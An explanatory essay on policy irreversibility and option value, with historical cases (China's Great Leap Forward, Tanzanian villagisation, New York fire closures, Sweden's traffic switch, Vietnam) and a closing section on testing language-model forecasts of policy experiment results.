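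Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value, a form of option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for it. The outcome must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and delay must offer a chance to learn, because the government gains nothing by waiting if no new information will arrive.

Quasi-option value always counts in favour of preservation, but the benefits of an irreversible project may still outweigh it, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*. Waiting can be irreversible too. A town that postpones treating its sewage may lose its local trout for good, but it can switch off a treatment plant that proves unnecessary. The OECD notes that both sides of the climate debate can cite irreversibility, because a country cannot recover what it spends on cutting emissions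 and cannot easily undo the warming if it waits.

There is little evidence on the size of quasi-option value. In a study of Costa Rican forests reported by the OECD, it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. But in a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

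Economists have also disagreed about how general the argument is, since the original proofs covered only all-or-nothing choices and simple benefits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the argument holds more widely than most had recognised. The argument can fail when people strongly dislike uneven consumption over time, because they may then refuse to give up present benefits for flexibility.

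### A ten-period example

Suppose a government is choosing policy for ten periods and values a benefit in the last period as much as one in the first. The present policy yields 50 a period. A new policy has a 40% chance of yielding 120 a period and a 60% chance of yielding nothing. The government will know which after using it for one period.

| What the government does | Expected total over ten periods |
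|---|---|
| Keeps the present policy | 500 |
| Adopts the new policy for good | 480 |
| Adopts the new policy and can drop it free after one period | 750 |
| Runs a free one-period pilot, then chooses | 752 |

If the government can't go back, the new policy is worth 0.4 × 1,200 = 480, so the government should keep the present one. If it can go back, it loses only the first period when the new policy fails, and trying the new policy is worth 0.4 × 1,200 + 0.6 × 450 = 750. The policy itself is no better in the second case, so the extra 270 comes entirely from being able to drop it.

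In the pilot, a small group tries the new policy for one period while the country keeps the present one. The total is 50 + 0.4 × 1,080 + 0.6 × 450 = 752. This is only 2 more than a direct trial, because in the first period the present policy yields 50 and the new one yields 48 on average. But the pilot is still worth 752 if the new policy is irreversible, since the government adopts it only after learning that it works.

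Advance information can therefore substitute for reversibility if it is reliable. If the pilot gave the right answer only four times out of five, and the government could not then reverse its choice, the total would fall to about 648. The same calculation would apply to a policy model used in place of the pilot.

The example also shows the mistake that Arrow and Fisher had in mind. If the chance of success were 50%, adopting the new policy for good would be worth 600, so a government that looked only at averages would commit to it immediately. It could expect 815 if it waited for a reliable pilot.

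Reversing a policy usually costs something. If the new policy has the original 40% chance of working, a government that has no pilot and must pay R to drop the policy if it fails can expect 750 − 0.6R from trying it. Trying it is better than keeping the present policy as long as R is below about 417, which is more than eight periods of the present policy's benefits. The limit is so high because the new policy is nearly as good on average as the present one. If the new policy had only a 20% chance of working, the limit would be 125.

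In Collingridge's dilemma, a policy becomes more expensive to reverse the longer it lasts. Suppose the cost of reversal rises by 60 every period. If failure becomes apparent after four periods, trying the policy is still worth 516. If it takes five periods, going back would cost 300 and the old policy could yield only 250 in the time left, so the government would keep a policy it knew to be useless.

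### Listokin's case for bold policies

The case for waiting depends on being able to learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) contrast oil drilling, where a company may have to sink a well to find out whether there is oil, with research on medicinal plants, which scientists can do without clearing the forest. If a government can learn about a policy only by adopting it, the case for adopting at least part of it is stronger.

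Listokin goes much further, arguing that uncertainty makes reversible policies more attractive, whereas incrementalists usually treat it as a reason for caution. A government can quickly drop a policy that turns out badly and may keep one that turns out well indefinitely. Other things being equal, it should therefore try the policy with the wider range of possible results.

A government that can undo a policy should sometimes try a bold one first, even when it looks much worse on average than a safe one. In Listokin's main example, the safe policy yields 50 a year. The bold policy costs 20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of yielding 120 a year and an 80% chance of yielding nothing, for an average of 24 a year. With future benefits discounted at 10% a year, the safe policy is worth 500. Trying the bold policy first, and returning to the safe one if it fails, is worth about 586.

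Listokin aims this argument at followers of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who wanted reform to proceed slowly enough that "the effect of each step is watched". Anyone who plans to reverse failed steps already assumes that governments can reverse policies, so to justify small steps over bold ones, they need to show that bold ones are harder to reverse. Listokin accepts that some are, but denies that uncertain policies are necessarily irreversible.

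This is a serious challenge to incrementalism, and it agrees with Bendor's finding that searching close to present policy is often a mistake. For many reforms, incrementalists can reply that a sweeping change is more likely than a small one to dismantle the arrangement a government would return to. That reply is much weaker when the old arrangement stays intact, as when a court changes a default rule in contract law, one of Listokin's favourite candidates for experiment.

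The argument is stronger when several governments can learn from one another. If the bold policy has only an 8% chance of working, trying it is worth 495 to a single state, slightly less than the safe policy. But if a second state of the same size can watch and copy a success, the average for the two states is about 525. Each state would rather let the other go first, so Listokin suggests subsidising states that experiment.

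Listokin says his advice changes as reversal gets harder. If the bold policy in his main example has to run for four years before anyone can judge it, trying it is worth slightly less than the safe policy. He also considers a policy that costs 20 and has a 60% chance of yielding 120 a year, where the government will learn whether it yields that much even if it waits. If adoption is irreversible, adopting now is worth 700 and waiting a year is worth 874. If the government can change any policy, old or new, only after four years, adopting now is worth 837 and waiting is worth 775. So he recommends bold policies when reversal is easy and caution when it is impossible. In between, a government may do best to choose the policy with the highest average value.

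The calculations also require a reasonable estimate of the possible outcomes. If experts underestimate both how well and how badly a policy might turn out, the case for trying it is stronger than they calculated. The case is weaker if they overlook only the ways it could fail, because the policy's average outcome is then worse than they think.

### Are policies more reversible than people think?

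Listokin believes policies are typically reversible, because the effects of a typical policy last only as long as the policy does. The most important exception is sunk costs, but these don't prevent a later government from changing course.

Listokin's definition makes this easier to defend, because a policy counts as reversible even if undoing it takes a long time. He mentions Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a constitutional policy that the country judged a failure and repealed. But the ban lasted from 1920 to 1933, and in his main example a delay of four years made the bold policy a bad bet. A policy can therefore be reversible by his definition and still take too long to reverse for his argument to work.

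Referendums in American states also suggest that policies tend to last. A proposal that narrowly passes is much more likely to be in force decades later than one that narrowly fails. If states freely revisited their decisions, most of that gap should have closed. Some of these policies may have lasted because people came to like them, so persistence doesn't prove that a state couldn't have repealed them, but it does suggest that governments often leave reversible policies in place.

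Listokin also separates irreversible harm from catastrophic harm. He notes that an economy may return to its previous level after a huge one-off financial loss, so the loss counts against the policy but doesn't remove the value of learning from it. This argument is reasonable for financial losses but works badly for a policy that kills people, because the deaths are permanent even if output recovers within a few years.

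He is more convincing when he says that how easily a policy can be reversed depends on the institution that makes it. Agencies can revise their rules more easily than legislatures can revise statutes, so his case for bold trials is stronger for an agency rule than for a constitutional amendment. Governments can also make reversal easier, for instance with sunset clauses, which end a law automatically on a set date.

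### Reform in stages

In *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1993) modelled the choice between introducing interdependent reforms all at once and introducing them in stages, with Eastern Europe's move from planning to markets in mind.

Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, explain the logic with two complementary reforms. If the government knew that the reforms would work, it should introduce them together, because complementary reforms do badly on their own, and if it knew that they would fail, it should introduce neither. Gradual reform makes sense only when the government is unsure whether the reforms will work and may have to reverse them. Even then, if it could reverse them without loss, it should try both at once.

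A made-up example shows why the loss from undoing a policy matters. A package of reforms is worth 100 if it works, and it is as likely to fail as to work. The first stage reveals whether it works, but partial reform causes a loss of 5 either way. Undoing the whole package would lose another 30, while undoing only the first stage would lose 5. Introducing everything at once is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 35, and proceeding in stages is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 42.5. If undoing the whole package also lost only 5, introducing it all at once would be better, at 47.5.

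Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual packages may also be easier to start. If success in the invented example is worth only 25, introducing everything at once has an expected value of −2.5, so a sensible legislature would refuse. The staged version has an expected value of 5, so the legislature might agree to it. Erbas (2002), in the International Monetary Fund paper *Primer on Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment*, gives a similar condition. Deferring some reforms may be best if they aren't sure to work and waiting does no more harm than reversing them would.

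But gradual reform can become harder to reverse once it is under way. Dewatripont and Roland advise governments to sequence reforms so that early ones create support for later ones. For example, a government might first let people open small shops, then rely on the shopkeepers to support free wholesale prices.

Investment can have a similar effect. A company that is unsure whether a sweeping reform will survive may put off building a factory, because waiting has option value for companies too. The journal version, Dewatripont and Roland (1995), finds that this value may be lower under gradual reform, so that companies invest more. Their 1993 paper adds that the investment may then make the reform harder to reverse.

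That is welcome if the reform is good, but a problem if it has a defect that appears only after the factories are open. Proceeding in stages keeps a reform easy to reverse at the beginning, when governments know least, and may make it harder to reverse later, when they know more.

### Reversals in the transition economies

Merlevede and Schoors used data from 25 formerly communist countries to estimate how likely a reversal has to be before gradual reform is the better choice. They measured reform using European Bank for Reconstruction and Development ratings, which run from 1 for a centrally planned economy to 4.3 for a market economy. New reforms reduced growth at first, while a higher level of past reform increased it. They assumed the damage from a reversal depends on its size and on how far reform had already gone.

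They then simulated an average country. It reaches the top of the scale in the fourth year under the fast strategy and in about the ninth under the gradual one. If nothing goes wrong, output under the fast strategy is lower at first but overtakes output under the gradual strategy in the fifth year. If the country instead slips back to a score of 2 in the third year, the fast reformer falls behind and doesn't catch up during the simulation.

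| What the government cares about | Chance of reversal above which gradual reform is better |
|---|---|
| Output at the end of the transition | 41–52% |
| Total output during the transition | 26–31% |
| Total output, with the future discounted | 22–28% |
| Output at an election in the fifth year | 8–12% |

The ranges reflect whether the reversal comes in the third, fourth or fifth year. If the election is before the fifth year, gradual reform always does better, because fast reform has not yet paid off. But voters can't see how the other strategy would have turned out. If they judge the government only by whether the economy is growing again, it may prefer to gamble on fast reform, which restores growth sooner if it isn't reversed.

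Reversals occurred in 12 of the 25 countries, or 48%, which seems to put most of them well inside the range where gradual reform is better, but this comparison favors gradual reform too much. Merlevede and Schoors counted even a small fall in a country's score as a reversal, while their simulated fast reformer falls from 3.3 to 2.0. The gradual reformer falls only from 2.2 to 2.0, so its penalty under their formula is about a tenth as large. They also applied the same chance of reversal to both strategies, although the speed of reform may itself affect whether a country reverses its reforms. Much of the case against fast reform also depends on their estimate of the short-run cost of new reforms, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

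The simulations also treat reversal differently from the ten-period example. In the example, a government reverses a new policy because it has failed, and the ability to do so is worth 270. In the simulations, reform is always beneficial in the end, so reversing it only does damage. The thresholds therefore show how gradual reform limits the loss when a country abandons a good policy, but they don't include the value of being able to abandon a bad one.

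## Where correction broke down in large planned interventions

The simulations of the transition economies left out governments that adopt a bad policy and then fail to abandon it. China did this in the Great Leap Forward, as did Tanzania when it forced farmers into villages and, according to critics, New York City when it closed fire companies in the 1970s. People gave warnings in all three cases, but correction broke down at a different one of the four stages each time.

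### Inflated harvests in China

In November 1957 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, declared that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. He launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to meet that goal. The government merged farms into large communes and shifted labour into industry. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that 41 million people, or 21% of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958.

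Some leaders, including the premier, Zhou Enlai, had argued for a slower pace. Mao made them openly confess their mistakes, and promoted people who supported him. Local officials then competed to report miraculous harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, which is physically impossible. Fan and colleagues have figures for 22 provinces, all of which exaggerated their 1958 output, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

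The central government knew that the harvest reports were too high, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration and still estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst, when it was actually about 200 million.

The exaggeration was deadly because the state based the amount of grain it took on expected output. Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes and the state takes 30%, leaving the villagers 70. If officials report 200 tonnes, the state takes 60 and the villagers keep 40. The false figures also distorted the next year's plans. Mao thought China had too much grain and proposed sowing less, and the sown area fell by about 10% in 1959. Output fell by 15% that year, yet the state took at least 10% more grain than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tons.

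In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the campaign and the false reports, but did not mention famine. Mao purged him, and frightened officials kept reporting high yields. Accurate figures existed in some places. The head of the national statistics bureau had advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the genuine numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

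Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain to find out who knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to villages that had run short. By 1959 the officials were selling more grain back to the worst-hit areas, but Beijing did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provincial officials knew about the famine and Beijing did not. If they are right, correction failed because the national leaders did not notice the problem. But leaders who knew about the famine and cared more about industry would have moved the grain in the same way, in which case correction failed because they chose not to act. Fan and colleagues find this unlikely, partly because Mao did reverse the policy in the end.

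In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) blame the famine on a procurement system too rigid to adjust to the current year's harvest. This would explain why more people died during the famine in regions that produced more food per person. Fan and colleagues reply that the same centralised system had adjusted before. After floods in 1954, Beijing cut the amount it took from Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent in another 0.45 million. But that shortfall could be blamed on the floods, while a poor harvest on the new communes would have embarrassed Mao.

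Mao learned of mass deaths in one part of Henan in October 1960, and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. In 1961 the government took less grain from villages, imported 5.81 million tons and sent millions of workers back to the countryside. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to about 2 million in 1961, although villages kept less grain per person in 1961 than in any of the previous three years. By their yearly figures, more than four-fifths of the deaths came in 1959 and 1960, before the government changed course.

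Meng and colleagues give a range of 16.5 to 45 million for estimates of the death toll, and an encyclopaedia article, *Great Leap Forward*, gives 15 to 55 million. Records from the period are poor, and each estimate depends on how many people would have died in normal years. Researchers also disagree about how much of the crop failure the government caused. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61% of the fall in grain output to policies that diverted resources from farming and took too much grain from farmers.

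### Compulsory villages in Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted the country's scattered farming families to live in villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water and people could farm partly in common. At first he insisted that they join by choice. By 1970 only 531,000 people, less than 5% of the mainland population, lived in such villages, according to Mapolu's *Tanzania*. In December 1973 Nyerere made living in villages compulsory. By 1977 more than 13 million people, about 90% of the rural population, lived in some 7,300 villages.

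Nobody knows exactly how many of them had to move, partly because officials in some regions simply relabelled existing settlements as planned villages. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), puts the number at five million or more. Mapolu gives as many as nine million for 1973 to 1975 alone, and Askew (2008), in *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard*, gives about ten million for the decade from 1967.

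The government had run many pilots, and most failed. Scott describes an influential scheme in which 300 settlers had four bulldozers, nine tractors and 150 labourers. Like China's trial sites with their extra spending, it showed very little about how an ordinary village would do. One of the more promising experiments was in the remote district of Songea, where fifteen villages had organised themselves much as Nyerere recommended, and their neighbours envied their school and mill. When officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villages protested, and in 1968 the government banned their association and seized its assets.

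In 1970, Nyerere gave officials fourteen months to move the whole population of the Dodoma region as a rehearsal for the national campaign. Planners had one day to design each village. When a member of parliament sided with villagers who objected, the authorities barred him from running again and put him under surveillance.

The national campaign was even more hurried. Soldiers and militia helped move people, and officials burned many of the old houses so that nobody could go back. This undermined the last stage of error correction by destroying the arrangement that a later government might have wanted to restore. Scott reports that about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. Tanzania had to spend 1.2 billion shillings on imported food, a sum that Nyerere said would have bought a cow for every family.

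The cause of the food shortages is disputed. Mapolu cites an economist who found that rainfall figures did not support blaming drought. But Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2025), in *State Building in a Diverse Society*, note severe droughts in several regions between 1974 and 1976. They also found that districts with drought in 1976 tended to have more of their people in villages. Drought may have driven hungry families to the villages, where the government was handing out relief. That would make it hard to separate the harm done by the policy from that done by the weather.

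In Tanzania, correction failed mainly because the government did not change course after it saw problems. President Nyerere toured new villages in early 1975 and saw houses strung out for miles along a road. He admitted that officials had moved people to places without water or enough farmland, but he said it was "absurd to pretend that these cases were typical", and the resettlement campaign went on. The government did not abandon the policy until the 1980s, and when people tried to return to their old homes, disputes broke out over who owned the land.

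Villagisation had benefits too. Carlitz and colleagues compared people of primary-school age during the campaign with older and younger people, in districts with more and less villagisation. In surveys about twenty years after the policy ended, the exposed group identified more strongly with Tanzania than with their own ethnic group. The researchers attribute this mainly to political education in the village schools. The exposed group also approved more of one-party rule and demanded less accountability from the government, which may have made later mistakes harder to correct.

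### The fire companies of New York

Fire alarms in New York doubled between 1964 and 1970. From 1968 the Fire Department worked with the New York City-Rand Institute on mathematical models of where to station its fire companies, each the crew of one engine or ladder truck. The project's own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, reports that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. The city also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably minor. The changes saved over $5 million a year.

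It is hard to measure how many lives a fire company saves, so the analysts used simpler measures. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discuss the use of such proxies. The most important was how far, or for how long, a company had to travel. Two of the project's analysts, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, published a simple rule for this in 1973:

D = c × √(A / n)

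For a given street layout, the average distance to the nearest free fire company is proportional to the square root of the area per location with a free company. If an area goes from nine such locations to eight, the average distance rises by 6%, but if it goes from four to three, the distance rises by 15%. A planner who wants to add as little travel as possible will therefore close companies where they are closest together. In New York, they were close together in poor neighbourhoods with many fires.

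The word "free" matters here because if five of the nine companies are usually out at fires, closing one leaves three available instead of four, and the true increase is 15%. The journalist Joe Flood argues in *The Fires* that RAND's analysis treated companies as if they were always available, which was far from true in the Bronx. Evidence that travel distance was a good proxy came five years after the first closures, when RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) reported "initial findings" relating damage to distance in 115,000 fires.

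Opponents took the city to court in 1972 and 1974. The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace obtained RAND's reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures, according to Verso's *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*. The trade magazine Fire Engineering (2012) reports that the Wallaces counted 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975, mostly from areas with many fires. Wallace (1988), in *A Synergism of Plagues*, linked the destruction of housing to the spread of AIDS in the Bronx. Flood's publisher, Penguin Random House, claims that decisions based on RAND's models led to fires that displaced more than 600,000 people.

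Wolfe, in *The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, disputes almost all of this. She knew the fire chief, John O'Hagan, and writes in his defence, but many of her points come from public records. She says RAND supplied tools and did not make the decisions. She found that the city disbanded seven of the twelve companies Flood emphasises and redeployed the other five, four of them within three-quarters of a mile. Fires killed 310 civilians in 1970, before the closures, and 245 in 1975. She also challenges a claim, repeated by New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*, that one neighbourhood had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. In the census, 836 is the number of homes in that area in 1970, and by 1980 there were 1,009.

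In *Born in Flames* (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield offers another explanation for the fires. A government-backed scheme let landlords insure buildings for far more than they were worth, and some then paid people to burn them. According to Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, the borough lost about 100,000 homes, a fifth of its housing, to arson and abandonment between 1970 and 1981. Public housing in the Bronx hardly burned at all, although the same fire companies served it, and fires declined once reforms had made arson less profitable. This is strong evidence that the fire company closures were not the main cause. The closures may still have made the fires worse, because a fire does more damage if the nearest company is busy, and solid construction may have helped to protect public housing.

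The main failure in New York was therefore in tracing the cause. Nobody set up a comparison that could separate the effects of the closures from those of arson, poverty and the 1975 staffing cuts, so there is no reliable estimate of the harm the closures did. The city did not simply reverse them, either. According to *Plague on our houses returns*, an opinion article by critics published in The Riverdale Press, later mayors closed more companies, including some in neighbourhoods that had lost companies in the 1970s.

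New York's intervention was also smaller than the other cases. The 1972 closures affected less than 2% of the city's fire companies, so they were a small step guided by a model.

### Scott's four conditions

Scott counts the Great Leap Forward and Tanzania's villagization campaign among the great human tragedies of the twentieth century. He argues that the worst state-led schemes combine four elements, all of them necessary. The first is administrative simplification, which makes a society "legible" to officials through things like maps, registers and fields in straight rows. The second is what he calls high modernism, an uncritical faith that experts can design a whole social order scientifically. The third is an authoritarian state willing to impose the design by force, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist.

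He considers the first two fairly harmless on their own, but dangerous when people cannot refuse the state's plans. A government needs registers to run vaccinations and pensions, and in parliamentary countries, where planners had to bargain with organised citizens, high modernism sometimes led to useful reform.

Scott also explains that such plans fail to meet even their own goals because every plan leaves out most of what people do to make things work. In a work-to-rule strike, for instance, employees can almost stop production by following the official rules exactly. In Tanzania, planners ignored the farmers, who knew which soils dried out and which crops to plant together.

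Scott's last two conditions concern error correction more than planning, because they silence the people who would notice a mistake or force a change. New York fits Scott's argument fairly well, since the city had courts, newspapers and angry residents, and on Ansfield's account the fire closures were at most a contributing cause of the damage.

In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist DeLong (1999) admired Scott's book but complained that its central argument belonged to Friedrich Hayek, who had said decades earlier that planners cannot gather the local knowledge people use every day. Hayek's version is important for understanding China because, in a market, a grain shortage raises the price, which anyone can see without asking an official. When China closed its private grain markets, the government lost a source of information that did not depend on frightened subordinates. Scott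 resists Hayek's conclusion because he thinks large-scale capitalism also imposes uniformity.

*Self reliance and the state* (Lal, 2014) criticises Scott and others for tracing Tanzania's failure to "something generic" about modern states that pursue development. Lal sees this as reflecting a growing suspicion of the national state and of development itself. Scott denies that he opposes planning or the state in general, but his choice of cases invites that reading. DeLong points out that he opened with German forests ruined by scientific management, when he could have described how systematic experiment improved English farming. Scott also drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge development project in a democracy, but cut it because the book was too long. That case would have been a useful test of whether his last two conditions are necessary.

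### Lee's case against large models

In 1973 the American planner Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which attacked seven flaws, or "sins", in the computer models that planners had built in the 1960s to predict land use, housing and transport across whole cities.

| Lee's name for it | What he meant | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | One model tried to copy a whole city and serve too many purposes | Little, and cheap computing makes it more tempting |
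| Grossness | Results were too coarse to help with real decisions | Models can now represent single households and streets |
| Hungriness | Models needed more data than anyone could collect | Data are far more plentiful, but detailed models need more of them |
| Wrongheadedness | A model's equations did not do what its builders believed | Little |
| Complicatedness | So many parts interacted that nobody could follow them | Often worse, since few people can explain a large neural network's output |
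| Mechanicalness | Rounding and repeated approximation introduced errors | Largely solved |
| Expensiveness | Models cost too much to build and run | Running one is now much cheaper, though checking it still takes skilled people |

Faster computers have dealt with mechanicalness and much of the expense, and they have helped with coarseness and data. The other three sins concern how well people understand a city and their own model, which more computing power does not improve. Complicatedness is especially bad for error correction because, if nobody can say why a model's results favoured a policy, it is harder to work out why the policy failed.

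Lee advised planners to begin with a particular problem and build very simple models. RAND's fire models mostly followed that advice, since they dealt with one service and used formulas that a fire chief could check. The dispute in New York shows that even a simple model can mislead its users if it measures the wrong thing or they forget its assumptions.

### How often large projects fail

Scott and the other critics chose these cases because they went badly. Even if large reforms ended in disaster no more often than small ones, a writer could still fill a book with large disasters. To learn whether large reforms are riskier, researchers need a record that includes the successes.

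The nearest thing to a broad record of large planned interventions is in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar who studies large projects, and Dan Gardner. It covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, including railways, dams, power stations and computer systems. Of these, 47.9% met their budget, 8.5% met both budget and deadline, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

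These figures are a good reason to distrust the forecasts for any large project. They do not show that such projects usually end in disaster, because a railway can open two years late and still be well worth having. Other researchers have also disputed Flyvbjerg's cost figures, which depend on the estimate he starts from. He uses the budget at the time of the decision to build, and a later estimate would usually produce a smaller overrun. Most of his projects are also things that people build, while villagisation was an attempt to change how millions of people lived.

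Nuclear power stations went over budget by 120% on average and large dams by 75%, but wind farms by only 13% and solar farms by 1%. Flyvbjerg attributes the low overruns of solar farms to their being built from many copies of the same small unit. Builders learn from the first panels and install the later ones better, whereas a nuclear station produces nothing until it is almost complete. So a very large project can go well if it is made of small parts that builders can learn from early on. This also supports Collingridge's preference for small units.

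### Sweden changes sides

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967. It was about as large a step as a government can take in traffic policy, and the government could not have taken it gradually because all vehicles had to switch sides at the same time.

Parliament approved the switch to driving on the right in 1963, although about 83% of voters had chosen to stay on the left in a 1955 referendum. A special commission spent four years preparing for it. Workers changed some 360,000 road signs, and the authorities kept most private cars off the roads on the night of the switch. On the following Monday, police recorded 125 traffic accidents, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, but rose again as drivers relaxed. Temporary speed limits probably contributed to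 the fall, so the fall doesn't show that driving on the right is safer.

Sweden could not have gone back to driving on the left cheaply, because it had spent over 600 million kronor and had bought buses with doors on the other side. But the planners had very good evidence in advance. Sweden's neighbours already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left, which suits driving on the right. This was wholesale design within the range of earlier experience, the kind Popper allowed engineers. Everyone also agreed on what failure would look like, and the planners would have seen it in the accident figures within days.

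### Escalation in Vietnam

The United States had about 900 military personnel in South Vietnam at the end of 1960. It had about 16,000 by the end of 1963, 23,000 a year later, 184,000 by the end of 1965 and 536,000 by the end of 1968. More than 58,000 Americans died in the war. Estimates of Vietnamese deaths run from about one million to more than three million.

The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. described the American escalation in Vietnam in *The Bitter Heritage* (1967) as a tragedy without villains, in which officials reasonably believed that each small step would be the last one needed. If he was right, incrementalism led the government to disaster even though it could look at the results before every step.

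Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, rejected this account in 1971. He argued that presidents usually knew their next step would not win the war, but took it because it would probably put off defeat until after the next election. In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts similarly argued that officials were mostly realistic about their chances, and that the policy process did what presidents wanted, which was to avoid losing.

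The troop figures also raise doubts about how small the steps were. Troop numbers grew almost eightfold in 1965, after President Lyndon Johnson committed large ground forces. Etzioni would probably have called that commitment a fundamental decision, preceded and followed by smaller ones.

Whichever account is right, small steps did not keep the policy reversible. In July 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned Johnson that heavy casualties would begin a "well-nigh irreversible process", because the country could no longer stop without humiliation. Johnson went ahead anyway. On Ellsberg's reading, the government noticed that its policy was failing and had a fair idea why, but no president was willing to accept the political damage of changing it.

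### Which features did the damage

Size multiplied the harm when other things went wrong. If Mao had tried his policies in one province, false harvest reports could have starved that province, but the rest of China would have had grain to send. But size alone does not explain these outcomes. Sweden took a very large step safely, and a series of mostly smaller steps by the United States ended in catastrophe. China's grain system coped with a crisis in 1954 but not in 1959, though it was equally centralised in both years.

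Speed did harm when governments acted before the evidence came in. Harvests come once a year, and the Chinese government cut the next year's sowing before it learned how wrong the last harvest estimate was. Tanzania's planners had no time to check whether a site had water. Sweden spent four years on checks before its switch to driving on the right, which took only minutes.

Suppressed criticism probably did the most damage. In China, provincial officials knew about the famine and had grain figures that could have exposed it, but they had seen Mao punish critics. In Tanzania, the government banned the villages that best understood its policy. The evidence is stronger for China, where relief worked quickly once Beijing accepted that there was a famine. Vietnam suggests that free criticism may not be enough if leaders have more to lose by changing course than by carrying on.

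The delays did so much damage because much of the harm could not be undone. China and Tanzania both eventually cancelled their policies, but that could not bring back the dead or let Tanzanian families return to houses that officials had burned. When a policy does permanent harm every month, a government that takes two years to admit the mistake loses most of the benefit of being able to repeal it.

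## How well AI predicts the effects of policies

In a few minutes, an AI forecast could give a government some of the information it would get from a pilot program. But neither a forecast nor a pilot can make up for being unable to undo a policy unless it is reliable. Researchers have tested the accuracy of AI forecasts mainly by asking language models to predict the results of experiments.

### Direct forecasts and simulated people

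Suppose the ministry with the hiring subsidy wants a forecast before it raises the payment. In a direct forecast, an official gives a model a description of the subsidy and the jobseekers, and asks by how many percentage points the share who find work will rise. The model returns a number and, if asked, a range. It can draw on anything in its training data, including trials of similar subsidies and economic theory.

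In a simulation, the official never asks about the effect. She writes profiles of, say, 1,000 employers, giving each a size, an industry and a region. She then asks the model to answer as each employer would, once under the old subsidy and once under the new one, whether it would hire a certain applicant. Let Yᵢ(1) be employer i's answer under the new subsidy and Yᵢ(0) its answer under the old one, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The simulated treatment effect for n employers is

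(1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

If 300 of the simulated employers would hire under the new subsidy and 260 under the old one, the effect is 4 percentage points.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, distinguish two ways such a simulation can go wrong. The profiles may not match the real population, or the policy may change the model's answers differently from how it changes real people's. Better profiles fix only the first problem.

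### Vivalt's test of direct forecasts

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the economist Eva Vivalt tested direct forecasts by models released as recently as this year. She started from the plans that researchers post publicly before they run an experiment. Two models without access to the results turned these plans into precise questions, such as how a set of pricing treatments would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. The forecasting models then received the plans and questions, without web access, and returned an expected effect and a range.

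Vivalt compared the forecasts with results that became public in 2026, after each model's cut-off date. Most of the 14,103 original questions had no clear match among the published results, and 1,459 questions from 36 papers passed all her checks. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has a cut-off of 30 April 2026, so she tested it only on the 862 questions from the 21 papers released after that date.

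To compare effects on different outcomes, Vivalt converted them into standard deviations, which measure how much an outcome varies from person to person. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average was 0.098. If half of all jobseekers find work, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so these errors would be about 2.7 and 4.9 points.

Vivalt also compared the models with two simple rules, one that always predicts no effect and one that predicts the average effect in the remaining papers. The table gives the mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily because it squares each error before averaging.

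| Forecast, for papers released since May 2026 | Mean squared error | After removing chance variation in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

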